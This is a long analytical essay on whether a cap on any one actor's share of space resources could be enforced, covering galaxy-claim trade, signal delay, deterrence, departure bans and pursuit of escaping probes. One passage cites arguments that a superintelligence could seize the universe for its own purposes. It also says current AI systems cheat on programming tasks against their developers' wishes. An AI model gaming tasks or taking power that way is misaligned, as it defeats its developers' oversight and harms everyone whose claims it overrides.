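Some resources might never go to private owners. Forethought lists scientific research, defence against aliens and impartial moral projects as things a galactic civilisation might want to fund collectively, and thinks compulsory taxes may be the best way to fund them. The epilogue to *AI 2040* describes a plan that gives 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically. The reply argues that this probably wouldn't change much, because people who fear permanent poverty will try to get rich before they try to be good, and the reward would be unusually easy to game.

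A common reserve complicates a cap in two ways. If half of all resources are in the reserve, a cap of 25% of the total lets one actor own half of all privately held resources. Whoever manages the reserve also controls 50% of the total, twice the limit. Unless a treaty divided management of the reserve among several independent bodies, the institution meant to serve everyone would control more resources than any other actor.

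### Whether people would sell their claims

*AI 2040*'s epilogue distributes claims to space resources widely and then lets people sell them. According to the reply, some people buy up others' galaxies, and wealth from before AGI becomes a permanent advantage in space. The epilogue presents the resulting underclass, which would be rich by 2026 standards, as a tolerable flaw in an otherwise wonderful future. The supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone may sell, but calls even that somewhat paternalistic.

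The reply objects that resources on this scale can extend life as well as provide luxuries. A second mansion adds little to the first, but a thousand galaxies can sustain a mind about a thousand times as long as one galaxy. A hundred billion stars like the Sun would give off about 10^55 joules over their lives, and a human body uses about 3 × 10^9 joules a year, so one galaxy could in principle support one person for about 3 × 10^45 years. People may reasonably disagree about whether someone who runs out of resources after that long has died of poverty. The reply still rates the future in Plan A as better than at least 95% of expected outcomes.

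The reply proposes making shares inalienable to prevent an underclass, so owners could not sell them, borrow against them or lease them out for a thousand years. American law already stops people from signing away Social Security benefits and most pension rights. The reply compares *AI 2040*'s design to the privatisation of Russian industry after the Soviet Union fell, when ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few people controlled much of what had been distributed.

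Some readers of *AI 2040* doubt that this would happen in space. Everyone would own about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and there may not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. One rough estimate of the market price of an average galaxy is $250 to $25,000. At the higher price, all the galaxies would cost about $500 trillion, as much as everything people own today. The lower price is 1% of the higher one because it assumes that a later government would reverse sales that looked blatantly unfair.

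The five billion galaxies needed to reach a 25% cap would cost $125 trillion at $25,000 each, which nobody could pay. At $250 each, they would cost $1.25 trillion. According to Phenomenal World, SpaceX's stock market debut made Elon Musk the first dollar trillionaire, so one person could already come close to affording them, though buying on such a scale would push the price up. Reconcentration therefore depends heavily on whether sellers know what their galaxies are worth. People in Plan A would be less desperate than Russians in the 1990s, since by 2035 they receive a yearly dividend worth $1.6 million each, but they may still want to sell a galaxy that pays nothing for millions of years.

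One commenter on the reply thinks any large inequality would keep growing even without such sales, because the rich can pay for laws that make them richer. The reply accepts that massive redistribution will probably remain politically impossible. Another commenter disagrees, arguing that superintelligence would undermine all of people's current reasons for accepting inequality: they think it rewards hard work, think markets need it, or hope to become rich themselves.

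### The case for letting people trade

A simple auction model shows what could be lost by banning sales. Most bidders care mainly about the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, so they bid up prices there and leave distant galaxies cheap. Two small groups want the distant galaxies' resources: altruists, who would use them for whatever is morally best, and rivals, who would use them for something incompatible. If both groups have equal budgets per person, the altruists' share of the distant resources is A/(A + R), where A and R are the numbers of altruists and rivals.

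Suppose one person in 10,000 is an altruist and one in 10,000 is a rival. A world with very few owners will probably have no altruists among them. For each number of owners, the table gives the altruists' average share, counting a world with neither group as zero, and the cap that would guarantee that many owners.

| Number of equal owners | Cap that guarantees at least this many | Altruists' expected share of distant resources |
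|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 50% |

With eight billion owners and free trade, altruists would still get about half of the distant galaxies. Without trade, they would keep only their original 0.01%, and most of the distant universe would belong to people who hardly cared about it. Trade would not threaten a cap in this model, because about 1.6 million altruists and rivals would share the distant galaxies and none would hold more than a tiny fraction.

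Trade could also help people support projects that they all value slightly. If each person values a shared project at a thousandth of their own favourite use of the same resources, a thousand of them can gain by each contributing a little. But having very many owners is risky, because one of them might want to destroy everything. A model that combines rough guesses about these effects suggests that the best number of owners is between 10,000 and a million, although it leaves out other reasons to prefer more.

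These results are fragile. If more than a tenth of owners are rivals, a few altruists can no longer secure much of the distant universe. The results also depend on owners differing as much as randomly chosen people do, but ten people who seized power together would probably think alike. And most people may come to want distant galaxies once they have everything they can use nearby.

The reply's concern about concentration and the case for trade are compatible if the law limits buyers instead of sellers. People could swap distant galaxies for nearby ones, but nobody could accumulate more than the cap, and everyone might have to keep a small share they could not sell. The difficult part would be detecting indirect control, since a buyer at the limit could leave a galaxy in the seller's name and pay the seller to follow orders.

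### Copies and descendants

Any scheme that allocates new claims per person gives people an incentive to multiply. Suppose each of eight billion people can claim an equal part of the next release, and one of them is a digital mind that can copy itself. It would need about 2.7 billion copies to collect 25%, which takes a little over 31 doublings, or about a month if it doubled every day. With enough copies, it could also outvote everyone else in a civic process.

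Inheritance Day avoids this problem by distributing everything once, to people already alive. Schemes with later rounds need another solution. One suggestion, made in reply to a commenter who raised cloning, is to count all the clones of one entity as a single owner. That seems right for a new copy, but less so for one that has lived separately for a thousand years and wants different things.

A cap is even harder to apply to descendants. A parent might raise millions of children, or build millions of AI systems, that are not copies of the parent but always do what the parent wants. The reply's author thinks that forcing offspring to share the parent's goals could violate the universal rights in *AI 2040*. A cap could instead count everyone who acts under common direction as one actor, but an inspector would then have to judge whether a million people who agree do so freely.

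### Whether claims would survive superintelligence

All these schemes assume somebody will honour claims people made before superintelligence existed. *On owning galaxies* calls this a huge failure of imagination. It argues that most goals a superintelligence might have would lead it to destroy the many specific conditions human life depends on, and that property rights would be an even stranger thing for it to preserve. Critics of the galaxy schemes see no reason to expect a superintelligence to give the universe to much less intelligent creatures who might later replace it, when it could keep the universe for its own purposes.

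Defenders of planning agree that if AI has goals hostile to ours, nobody will own anything. But they think future AI may instead follow a written specification from its developer, as today's systems do to some extent. These specifications include instructions to serve users and obey the law. If superintelligence follows soon after AI that works like a good remote employee, there may be no time to replace this approach, and courts, companies and money could survive the transition. A chief executive who wanted the AI to serve only him would need help from many colleagues, any of whom might report him.

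Sceptics answer that current systems cheat on programming tasks against their developers' wishes. They also say that companies wrote the specifications for chatbots, which rarely face a choice between obeying and taking power. Even if the AI obeys, the few people who direct it could become a new ruling class and ignore older owners, much as industrialists pushed aside landed aristocrats.

That last possibility is a bigger problem for a cap than for ordinary property. The owner of one galaxy needs the people who control the AI to leave that galaxy alone, but a cap works only if they limit their own share. A cap would therefore achieve little unless several parties already shared control of the AI when they agreed to it, and each could stop the others from changing the AI's instructions.

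## What signal delay does to enforcement

Even if several parties share control of AI and agree to a cap, somebody has to enforce it where the resources are. The enforcer must detect when an actor exceeds the cap, decide what to do, and respond in a way that changes what the actor holds. News of a violation travels no faster than light, and ships carrying a response travel more slowly.

The table compares signal delay, the time light needs to cross a distance, with journey times. The first three journeys are real. The rest assume a ship travelling at half the speed of light, which nobody can build yet.

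| Distance | Signal delay, one way | Journey time |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 3 days (Apollo 11) |
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 7 months (Perseverance) |
| Earth to Neptune | About 4 hours | 12 years (Voyager 2) |
| The Sun to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
| One side of the Milky Way to the other | About 100,000 years | About 200,000 years |
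| The Milky Way to the Andromeda galaxy | About 2.5 million years | About 5 million years |

### Enforcement among the planets

The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* argues that even signal delays within the solar system would weaken central authority. It gives the delay to Mars as 4 to 24 minutes, slightly more than the distances imply. When facts can change before instructions arrive, it says, jurisdiction "begins to decay with distance", and no single capital could govern in the ordinary way.

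In an emergency, such as a failing airlock near Mars, a crew cannot wait 40 minutes for an answer from Earth, but exceeding a cap is slow. An industry that doubles every eight months grows by about 0.05% in the four hours a signal takes from Neptune, so an inspector on Earth would lose almost nothing by waiting. The East India Company's directors governed from London by letters that spent about half a year at sea, roughly a thousand times the delay from Neptune. Their officers in India sometimes started wars without permission, but the directors could still replace them.

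Travel time and force limit enforcement much more than signal delay does. A signal from Mercury reaches Earth in 4 to 12 minutes, but NASA's MESSENGER probe took more than six and a half years to reach orbit around Mercury. An industry that doubled every eight months would grow about a thousandfold in that time. Better engines could shorten the trip to months, but the enforcer would still need enough force to win when it arrived.

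A laser would be faster. Infrared light from a mirror a kilometre across would spread to a spot about 400 metres wide over the distance from Earth to the Sun, which is narrow enough to aim at particular collectors. An enforcer with enough power in space could therefore act within minutes of seeing a violation. But whoever owns the most collectors would be best able to power such a laser, and that actor may be the violator.

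An essay in The Space Review predicts that authorities in space will rely more on denying access than on force. They could refuse docking, fuel, communications or insurance, and an embargo might consist of letting a station's access keys expire. The essay compares this to the G7 countries' price cap on Russian oil, which they enforced through shipping, finance and insurance. Russia avoided much of that pressure by using old tankers that sailed without Western insurance.

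Denying access works only while an actor needs something from outside. An embargo on chips could stop the lunar industry that Metzger and colleagues propose, but only until its machines made all their own electronics. An enforcer operating among the planets therefore has plenty of time to notice a violation but may have only a few years to act on it.

### A response to the nearest stars

Between the stars, delay becomes a serious problem in its own right. If an enforcer at distance d sees a violation and immediately sends ships at speed v, they arrive after

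d/c + d/v

where c is the speed of light. The first term is the time the news takes and the second is the journey. For Alpha Centauri A and B, two Sun-like stars 4.4 light-years away, a response at half light speed takes 4.4 + 8.8 = 13.2 years.

An industry that doubled every year would double about 13 times before the ships arrived, growing roughly 9,000-fold. If it began with a million tonnes of machinery, it would end with about nine billion tonnes. It would be unlikely to run out of material, since a single asteroid two kilometres across could supply that much. An industry that doubled every month could match Mercury's mass before anyone on Earth knew it had started, unless heat slowed it down.

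With ships traveling at 80% of light speed, the response takes 9.9 years, and even faster ships could not bring it below 8.8 years.

Stopping at the destination also takes a lot of fuel or a lot of time. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a ship that brakes from half light speed with a fission rocket must have about a million times the mass of its cargo at launch. An enforcement fleet that delivers 1,000 tonnes would then need a launch mass of about a billion tonnes. Fusion would reduce this to about 670,000 tonnes and antimatter to about 2,600. A magnetic sail, which brakes by deflecting the thin gas between the stars, needs no fuel. But *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (Muehlhauser 2014), an interview, cites an estimate that the sail would take about two centuries to slow a ship from 99% of light speed.

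Alternatively, the enforcer could send a few grams of self-replicating machinery and build its force on arrival. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, a report on how competing groups might settle the universe, estimates that bringing a new system's resources into use would take about 40 years. The violator would already have a 13-year start and could keep building during that time. A missile would avoid this delay because it doesn't need to stop, but it could only destroy collectors, not take them over.

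Delay also distorts the measurement of shares. Suppose four equally large settlements each lie 4.4 light-years from the other three and all double in size every year. Each holds 25% of the total, so all comply with a 25% cap. But an auditor at any one of them sees the others as they were 4.4 years ago, when they were about a twentieth of their present size, and would calculate that the local settlement holds 88%. Auditors could correct for the growth they expect, but they would then be assuming the growth rates they are supposed to check. They could instead compare everyone's holdings on an agreed past date, which would give a fair comparison but one that is years out of date.

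Decisions take even longer if distant settlements share authority. A council whose members live up to 50 light-years from a central star needs a century to hold one vote, because the proposal takes up to 50 years to reach them and their replies take just as long to return. An enforcer already stationed at the destination with authority to act would avoid nearly all of these delays, if people could trust it.

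### Deterrence by withdrawing cooperation

An enforcer that cannot arrive in time might still deter violations by threatening to withdraw something later. In its essay on AI enforcers, Forethought describes a bargain between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl spends some of his resources creating as much pleasure as possible, which Andy values for its own sake. In return, Andy runs digital copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep spending those resources for two million years before any evidence can reach him. Even then he may not detect the cheating, because computers producing pleasure could look the same from a distance as computers running copies of him.

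Forethought concludes that any system that relies on observing and punishing wrongdoing across millions of light-years will fail. But whether delay alone would ruin the bargain depends on how patient Andy is.

Suppose cheating brings an actor an extra g a year for T years. The others then find out and withdraw their cooperation, which leaves the actor worse off by l a year forever. Let δ be the yearly discount factor, the value today of receiving one unit next year. (With 1% discounting, δ is 0.99.) The gains are worth g(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ) today, and the losses are worth lδ^T/(1 − δ). Complying pays when the losses are at least as large as the gains, which simplifies to

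δ^T ≥ g/(g + l)

If the yearly gain and the yearly loss are equal, the right-hand side is a half, and with 1% discounting T can be at most about 69 years. For other cases, the table gives the longest delay at which complying is still the better choice.

| Yearly discounting | Yearly loss equal to the gain | Yearly loss 99 times the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 458 years |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 4,600 years |
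| 0.0001% | 693,000 years | 4.6 million years |

Greater patience extends the limit more effectively than harsher threats do. Discounting the future a tenth as much extends it tenfold, while making the penalty 99 times as large extends it less than sevenfold.

The distance over which a 69-year limit allows deterrence depends on what the others withdraw. If they stop sending research results, the violator loses nothing until news of its cheating has reached them and the last results they sent have arrived. T, the delay before the violator loses anything, is then twice the signal delay, so deterrence works up to about 34 light-years away, a range that includes a few hundred star systems. For Andromeda, T would be about five million years, and deterrence would work only if the actor discounted the future by no more than about one part in seven million a year.

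People are not nearly that patient. Even an actor that cared equally about every year would have to discount later years for the chance that the arrangement ends. A 1% yearly risk that a trading partner collapses or changes its values has the same effect as discounting by 1% a year.

Advanced AI might make this risk very small. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by Will MacAskill, describes how a government could give an AI the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies of the AI in several places, and later reload the original to check that newer systems had not drifted from that goal. Rulers might also live indefinitely or design successors who shared their values. These methods could keep a bad regime in power for millions of years, but they could also make a settlement stable enough for a very distant penalty to matter. Forethought's claim that distant punishment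 must fail is therefore too strong if it rests on delay alone.

A cap would still face other obstacles. In the formula, l is the violator's net loss after the others withdraw. If the violator can keep the resources it took, l is positive only if the lost cooperation is worth more to it than those resources. Research results from neighbours might be worth more than an extra asteroid, but perhaps not more than an extra galaxy. The neighbours would also lose by ending the trade. Forethought expects actors in nearby galaxies not to intervene when somebody breaks the rules, and each would have a reason to let the others punish the violator.

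### Groups that leave for good

Deterrence works on actors who want something from those they leave behind. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) consider groups that might prefer to escape, and ask what would happen if law enforcers pursued criminals in deep space or powerful groups tried to constrain weaker ones. They assume that people can expand manufacturing to fully use any new resources and can copy natural processes, including some mental ones.

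On those assumptions, any spacefaring group of reasonable size could escape or expand fairly easily. It would most likely either flee at a significant fraction of light speed or claim as many resources as possible. A powerful group could also expand to prevent others from escaping. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that what society in space looks like may depend on which groups expand first and under what circumstances.

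Expanding to prevent escape is an awkward way to enforce a cap, because an enforcer that claimed everything first would itself become the largest holder, unless it held those claims for others and eventually gave them up.

Sandberg adds that a group can escape permanently if it settles beyond the distance its rivals can ever reach. A head start alone achieves little, because only about four galaxies pass out of reach each year. A group that left a year before its equally fast pursuers could put only about that many beyond their reach.

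The enforcer's speed matters far more. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, an enforcer limited to half the speed of light could never reach about 97% of the galaxies open to a group travelling at 99% of the speed of light. According to Sandberg, stopping every billion years to accelerate again would extend the enforcer's range by 86%. It could then reach about six times as many galaxies, but most of those open to the faster group would still be out of reach.

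Sandberg's model favours the richer side if all actors can see what the others are doing. A group with more resources can send equally heavy probes to the same places faster and arrive first. If the poorer group concentrates on a few targets, the richer one can do the same. A coalition of law-abiding actors could therefore beat a smaller group to every destination it tried to claim. This advantage disappears if the smaller group launches early in secret, or if both sides reach the top speed that dust and radiation allow. Extra resources then give the richer side more chances of success but don't let it arrive earlier.

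### Whether defenders have the advantage

If an enforcer reaches a violator, the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. A place is defence-dominant if holding it takes far fewer resources than conquering it. *Persistent Path-Dependence* notes that castles and trenches once favoured defenders, until people invented ways to overcome them. Once every important technology has been invented, such an advantage could last. If star systems are strongly defence-dominant, their first owners could keep them indefinitely, and even later trades would depend heavily on who started with what.

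One researcher guesses, without a model, that an attacker would need about five times the defender's resources, and perhaps as much as 20 times, to take over a star system with a Dyson swarm. The argument relies heavily on distance. An attacker 100 light-years away sees the defences as they were a century ago, and its weapons need at least another century to arrive. It must then wait a further century to learn whether they worked. The defender has energy and material close at hand and can repair the damage. Defenders could also keep ships outside the system and rebuild after a defeat.

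A cloud of debris around the system could give early warning of missiles but not of lasers, although the researcher expects it to warn of both, and of particle beams. Suppose a missile travelling at 90% of light speed hit debris a thousand times as far from the star as Earth is from the Sun. The flash would reach the defenders about 15 hours before the missile could. But the flash from debris hit by a laser would arrive at the same moment as the laser.

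The defender's advantage would also take time to develop. The researcher expects fights between newly arrived spacecraft to favour the attacker for about 20 years, until the settlers have built a simple swarm. If news of a violation travels at light speed and the enforcer's ships travel at half that speed, the ships arrive within 20 years of the violation only if the star is less than about 6.7 light-years away. Only the Alpha Centauri system, Barnard's Star and a pair of brown dwarfs are that close to the Sun. Everywhere else, an enforcer that waited for a violation would probably face finished defences.

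These guesses imply that only a low cap could be enforced by attack. If an attacker needs k times the defender's resources, everyone else together can overpower an actor with share s only when (1 − s)/s ≥ k, so s can be at most 1/(1 + k). That is about 17% when k is 5 and under 5% when k is 20. An actor at the limit of a 25% cap faces opponents with only three times its resources. Even if the lower guess of 5 is right, all of them together could not force it back below the limit.

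The same arithmetic makes conquest by a large actor less likely. If k is 5, an actor would need about 83% of all resources to defeat everyone else together. An actor with 25% could still overrun any single settlement that held less than 5%, especially if the settlement's allies were too far away to help in time. Small settlements would be safe only if they could combine their defences before an attack.

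Sandberg assumes in *Space races* that nobody can take resources another group has claimed. An advanced group could destroy its own resources rather than surrender them, so an invader would use up a lot of resources and gain nothing. Sandberg acknowledges that this would not deter an invader with other goals. The enforcer of a cap is such an invader, because it wants the violator to have less. If the violator destroyed its excess holdings, the enforcer would achieve that goal, although nobody else could then use those resources.

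Nobody has shown that defenders would win. In the 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, Sandberg listed as an open question whether the occupants of a galaxy could keep out replicating probes. He thought much of long-term strategy might depend on the answer, including how much of their resources people would have to devote to defence.

Pessimists expect distance to make conflict worse. The philosopher Émile Torres has argued that settlements with no common authority would live in constant fear of attack, as Thomas Hobbes imagined people living without a government. A published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, rejects this picture as largely flawed. If attack is easy, both fear and enforcement become more likely, because the weapons that threaten a law-abiding settlement could also punish a violator.

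If defence is easy, it protects everybody who has settled, whether or not they obeyed the cap. Forethought gives the example of a settlement that creates astronomical suffering while no one else can stop it. A less extreme case is an actor that quietly takes 40% of the galaxies under a 25% cap. Once it has built its defences, the others may have to accept its share permanently.

### What a cap is for at a distance

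A distant actor that exceeds the cap may not matter to anyone else. The cap is supposed to stop one actor from dominating the others, and resources that can never affect other people give their owner no power over them.

Suppose one actor sends its probes 10 billion light-years in one direction, and everyone else sends theirs 10 billion light-years in the opposite direction. By today's distances, they end up 20 billion light-years apart, but anything leaving now can cover at most 16.5 billion. Even if the first actor owns 60% of all settled galaxies, it can't use them to conquer, bribe or even threaten the others. The same isolation will eventually affect almost everyone. Sandberg expects the accelerating expansion of the universe to separate clusters of galaxies completely in about 100 billion years.

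Gravity binds the nearby Andromeda galaxy to the Milky Way, so cosmic expansion will never carry it out of reach. An actor that owned most of both galaxies could threaten everyone else in them for as long as their stars lasted, unless defence was very easy. The domination argument is therefore strongest in the solar system, still has some force in our own group of galaxies, and is weak for the billions of galaxies beyond.

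Owning distant galaxies can bring power before anyone leaves for them. If people can trade claims, the owner of a billion distant galaxies can sell some on Earth and use the money to buy companies, weapons or political support. At the lower price estimate of $250 per galaxy, all billion claims would be worth $250 billion. A cap that ignored distant galaxies would need to keep their owners from using them as money or collateral.

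The owner would also have power over anyone who lived in those galaxies. A cap could limit how many people one owner governed, but it would not protect the people that owner still governed. Rules against slavery and torture would protect them more directly, if anyone could enforce those rules there.

A limit on shares would not prevent dangers that don't depend on an actor's size. Forethought mentions false vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a bubble expands at light speed and destroys all particles inside it. If physics allows someone to cause this, a settlement with a billionth of all resources might be as dangerous as one with half of them.

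Fairness is a separate reason for a cap, and it applies even if the actors never make contact. An actor that takes 60% of the galaxies leaves less for everyone else. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a world whose two halves don't know about each other, as if nobody had yet crossed the Atlantic, and asked whether it would be bad for one half to be much better off. People who think inequality is bad in itself say yes. People who object to inequality only when somebody has acted unjustly may see nothing wrong with this world.

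Even that second group could object to an unequal division of space. The two halves of Parfit's world never agreed to anything, but the future owners of distant galaxies would all start on or near Earth, where they could have chosen different shares. If one of them used a temporary lead to take most of the unclaimed space, the others could reasonably complain about how the division came about.

Fairness does not necessarily require a cap. A guaranteed minimum could give everyone more than they would ever use, and some people would then see nothing unfair in one actor having much more. Ensuring fairness also requires more from an enforcer than preventing domination does. Destroying a violator's excess collectors would reduce its power, but it would not give the other claimants their share. Once the galaxies a violator had taken were out of reach, nobody could return them or collect compensation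 from it.

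## Controlling what leaves the solar system

The first probes to other stars will all have to start near the Sun. Before a launch, inspectors are at most a few light-hours away, and anyone who objects can still stop the launch or bargain over it. Afterwards, objectors face years of signal delay and eventually a settlement that may be very hard to attack. Sandberg warns that people can't enforce coordination over large distances, so losing contact before agreeing on good ground rules could cause major waste. A guest interviewed by 80,000 Hours suggests working out beforehand some things that should be true for all our descendants.

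Departure may therefore be the last point at which a common authority can enforce a cap. The authority could ban departures temporarily, license them one by one, or ban them permanently.

### Temporary bans, licences and permanent bans

A temporary ban is probably the easiest option to agree on, because it would delay travel to other stars without ruling it out. Forethought suggests that new space laws include a clause allowing travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement. It thinks this could pass without much opposition, presumably because nobody is likely to make such a trip soon.

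Forethought's precedent for temporary rules is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Countries joined under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

A ban could also exempt journeys that inspectors have verified as scientific. The inspections would have to be extremely thorough, since a 30-gram replicator like the one in Armstrong and Sandberg's design could fit inside almost any instrument.

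Licensing would let settlement begin while the authority kept some control over it. A licence could name the destination, count it towards the holder's share and limit the number of probes. It could also require every probe to carry an enforcer.

But a group that is allowed to make short trips can use them to prepare for a long one. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends a probe at 83% of light speed to a target 200 light-years away, and it arrives after 240 years. A poorer group that can reach only 55% of light speed would need 361 years. If the poorer group first settles nearby stars and uses their energy for the long flight, it can arrive after 214 years, ahead of the richer group. Sandberg estimates that bringing a new system into use would take 40 years, which would cancel that lead, but the strategy would still work over much longer distances.

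A permanent ban on leaving the solar system would keep everything in use close enough to inspect, which would make a cap much easier to enforce. However, the ban would have to work every year. Suppose 1,000 groups each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of getting a probe past the ban. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1% in a year, 10% in a century and 63% in a thousand years.

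### Why a cap on energy does not limit reach

A cap on energy could not replace controls on departure, because launching probes takes little energy. In Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion design, launching probes to every galaxy within reach takes about six hours of the Sun's output. An actor using all of a 25% cap would need one day, and an actor with 1% of the Sun's output would need 25 days.

These times assume, as before, a 30-gram replicator and two probes per galaxy travelling at 80% of light speed. They also assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power and that the launcher transfers half of that power to the probes.

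The table also shows the times for Armstrong and Sandberg's heaviest replicator and for a slower expansion within the Milky Way. The Milky Way column assumes that two fission probes go to each of 250 billion stars at a tenth of light speed. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket equation, a probe carrying a 30-gram replicator has a launch mass of only about 0.4 kilograms.

| Share of the Sun's output | All galaxies in reach, 30 g replicator | All galaxies in reach, 500 t replicator | All stars in the Milky Way, 30 g replicator |
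|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 hours | 11,400 years | About 1 second |
| 25% | 1 day | 46,000 years | 5 seconds |
| 1% | 25 days | 1.1 million years | 2 minutes |
| One millionth | 680 years | 11 billion years | 16 days |

The replicator's weight affects these times far more than any plausible cap does. But a cap on energy wouldn't be effective even if each replicator weighed 500 tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could cut the energy needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. An actor with 1% of the Sun's output would then need between 1,100 and 11,000 years to launch the 500-tonne replicators. It would need about 70 years to send them to every star in the Milky Way.

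Dust is much thicker between the stars than between galaxies, so two probes per star may be too few. But an actor with 1% of the Sun's output could still send 1,000 times as many of the light probes in less than two days.

A cap could count destinations instead of energy. It would treat each launch as a claim on the probe's destination, so an actor with 1% of the sunlight could not spend 25 days claiming most of the reachable universe. Inspectors would need to know about every launch.

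### Catching a probe that has left

If somebody launches without permission, a faster probe may be able to catch the fugitive. Suppose the fugitive leaves at speed v₁ and the pursuer leaves d years later at speed v₂, with both speeds given as fractions of light speed. By Sandberg's formula, the pursuer is first to reach a point L light-years away if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

If a fugitive leaves at half light speed and a pursuer follows ten years later at 80% of light speed, the bracket is 2 − 1.25 = 0.75. The pursuer catches up at 10/0.75, or about 13.3 light-years, after travelling for about 17 years. The table gives other cases with the same ten-year start.

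| Fugitive's speed, as a share of light speed | Pursuer's speed | Length of the chase | Distance from the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2.5 years | 1.3 light-years |
| 50% | 80% | 17 years | 13 light-years |
| 80% | 99% | 42 years | 42 light-years |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1,100 years | 1,100 light-years |
| 99% | 100% (a laser beam) | 990 years | 990 light-years |

A probe already near light speed is almost impossible to catch. If it travels at 99% of light speed, a laser beam fired ten years after its launch would take 990 years to reach it.

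Slower probes can still escape a pursuer by stopping early. About 30 known star systems lie within 13.3 light-years of the Sun, and a probe travelling at half the speed of light could stop at any of them before its pursuer arrived. It would reach Alpha Centauri after 8.8 years, before the pursuer had left.

The pursuer must also find the fugitive, a small, cold object that may have changed course. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that the authorities may not learn which way a group has gone until it is too late to catch up. A group could also send many probes in every direction and rely on the pursuer missing some.

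### Spotting a launch

Inspectors would have a much better chance of stopping a fast probe before launch, because the launcher is hard to hide. Each 15-tonne fusion probe leaves with about 9 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy, as much as humanity now uses in 18 months. A launcher that is 50% efficient would lose the same amount, mostly as heat. Even at a million times Earth's gravity, an electromagnetic gun would need a barrel about six million kilometres long, 16 times the distance to the Moon, to accelerate the probe. A laser could do this without a barrel, but it would still have to supply the probe's kinetic energy.

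A slow launch is much easier to hide. Sending the 0.4-kilogram probe off at a tenth of light speed takes about 3.4 × 10^14 joules, which a large power station generates in four days. That much energy use might go unnoticed in a solar system full of industry. At the same acceleration, the gun would still be about 46,000 kilometres long, so inspectors would do better to look for long guns and powerful lasers than for unusual energy use. Pursuers could easily overtake such a slow probe, but only if somebody had seen it leave.

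A group trying to take over the universe discreetly from our solar system would have to hide from neighbours who could inspect its factories. Armstrong and Sandberg think that doing it discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly, but they were considering aliens hiding from astronomers in another galaxy.

### What one escaped probe could do

One escaped probe could matter a great deal because it can copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that two or three generations of replicators could take nearly every star. A probe that traveled to Alpha Centauri at half the speed of light and spent 40 years building industry there could launch its own probes about 49 years after leaving the Sun, beyond any licensing authority's control.

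This would not necessarily give its owner control of the galaxy. News of its arrival would reach the Sun 4.4 years later, so everyone else would have more than three decades to launch from a much richer base. They could reach almost every destination first, but they would have to abandon the ban to do it. A single escape, or even a convincing rumour of one, could therefore start the rush that the ban was meant to prevent.

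According to Armstrong and Sandberg, if a dominant group expanded first to prevent escapes, its "police probes" could leave the resources unused and only stop anyone else from taking them. A government that wanted to keep everyone at home might therefore have to send its own machines to most of the universe.

### The case for waiting

A delay would give people time to decide what they want from space. Forethought expects only a short period, perhaps a few years, between people realising that widespread settlement is coming and the settlement itself. In that time, people would have to decide whether past generations and digital people have claims, how many star systems to leave as nature reserves, and what to do about aliens.

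Getting the answers wrong could do far more harm than being late. Sandberg cites an argument that using resources too early can reduce their value by a factor of 10^30, because the same energy would allow far more computing once the universe is much colder. Critics have disputed the physics behind this figure.

One researcher thinks dangers that spread between stars are a strong reason to wait. These include false vacuum decay (the expanding bubble mentioned earlier), hostile self-replicating machines, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that converts ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. A contagious and ruinous idea might also bring down one civilisation after another.

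The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of such risks every century. If each of N settlements independently has a chance p of starting a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, the chance is 0.1% for 1,000 settlements, 63% for a million, and practically 100% for a billion.

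This calculation depends heavily on the settlements acting independently. If copies of one cautious AI ran them all, or if advanced civilisations tended to agree that such experiments were wrong, extra settlements would add much less risk. The dangers may also not exist. The researcher's estimate of the chance that they are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation has varied between 20% and 70%.

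Waiting helps only if people learn something useful in the meantime. Physicists might discover that vacuum decay is impossible, or learn how much energy it takes to trigger. If triggering it took the output of several stars, a cap on resources could stop any single actor from doing so, but several actors could still combine their energy, and an enforcer with more energy than anyone else could trigger it alone. If a small laboratory could trigger it, a cap would be useless, and the temporary ban might have to become permanent.

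Other arguments for staying home are more political. According to a 2020 Centauri Dreams review of his book *Dark Skies*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney wants humanity to prohibit technologies whose risks outweigh their rewards, including space colonisation and the use of space resources. This would go much further than a ban on interstellar departures, because it would also stop asteroid mining. In Nautilus, Émile Torres draws on Deudney's work to argue that colonising the universe could make human annihilation more likely.

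The reviewer objects that any technology can do great good or great harm, depending on who uses it. In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford (2022) proposes using institutions to manage the social and geopolitical risks of expansion. This approach is most likely to work before anyone leaves the solar system, while the institutions can still reach everyone.

### Would people waste resources by racing?

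A ban might also prevent a wasteful race. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes a wave of settlement in which "seeds" grow into colonies around stars and then launch more seeds outward. If nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled stars, only colonists with the highest sustainable average speed stay at the front. Those who stop to use resources for anything other than expansion fall behind. Hanson uses this selection effect to predict how long colonists stay at a star and how many seeds they launch.

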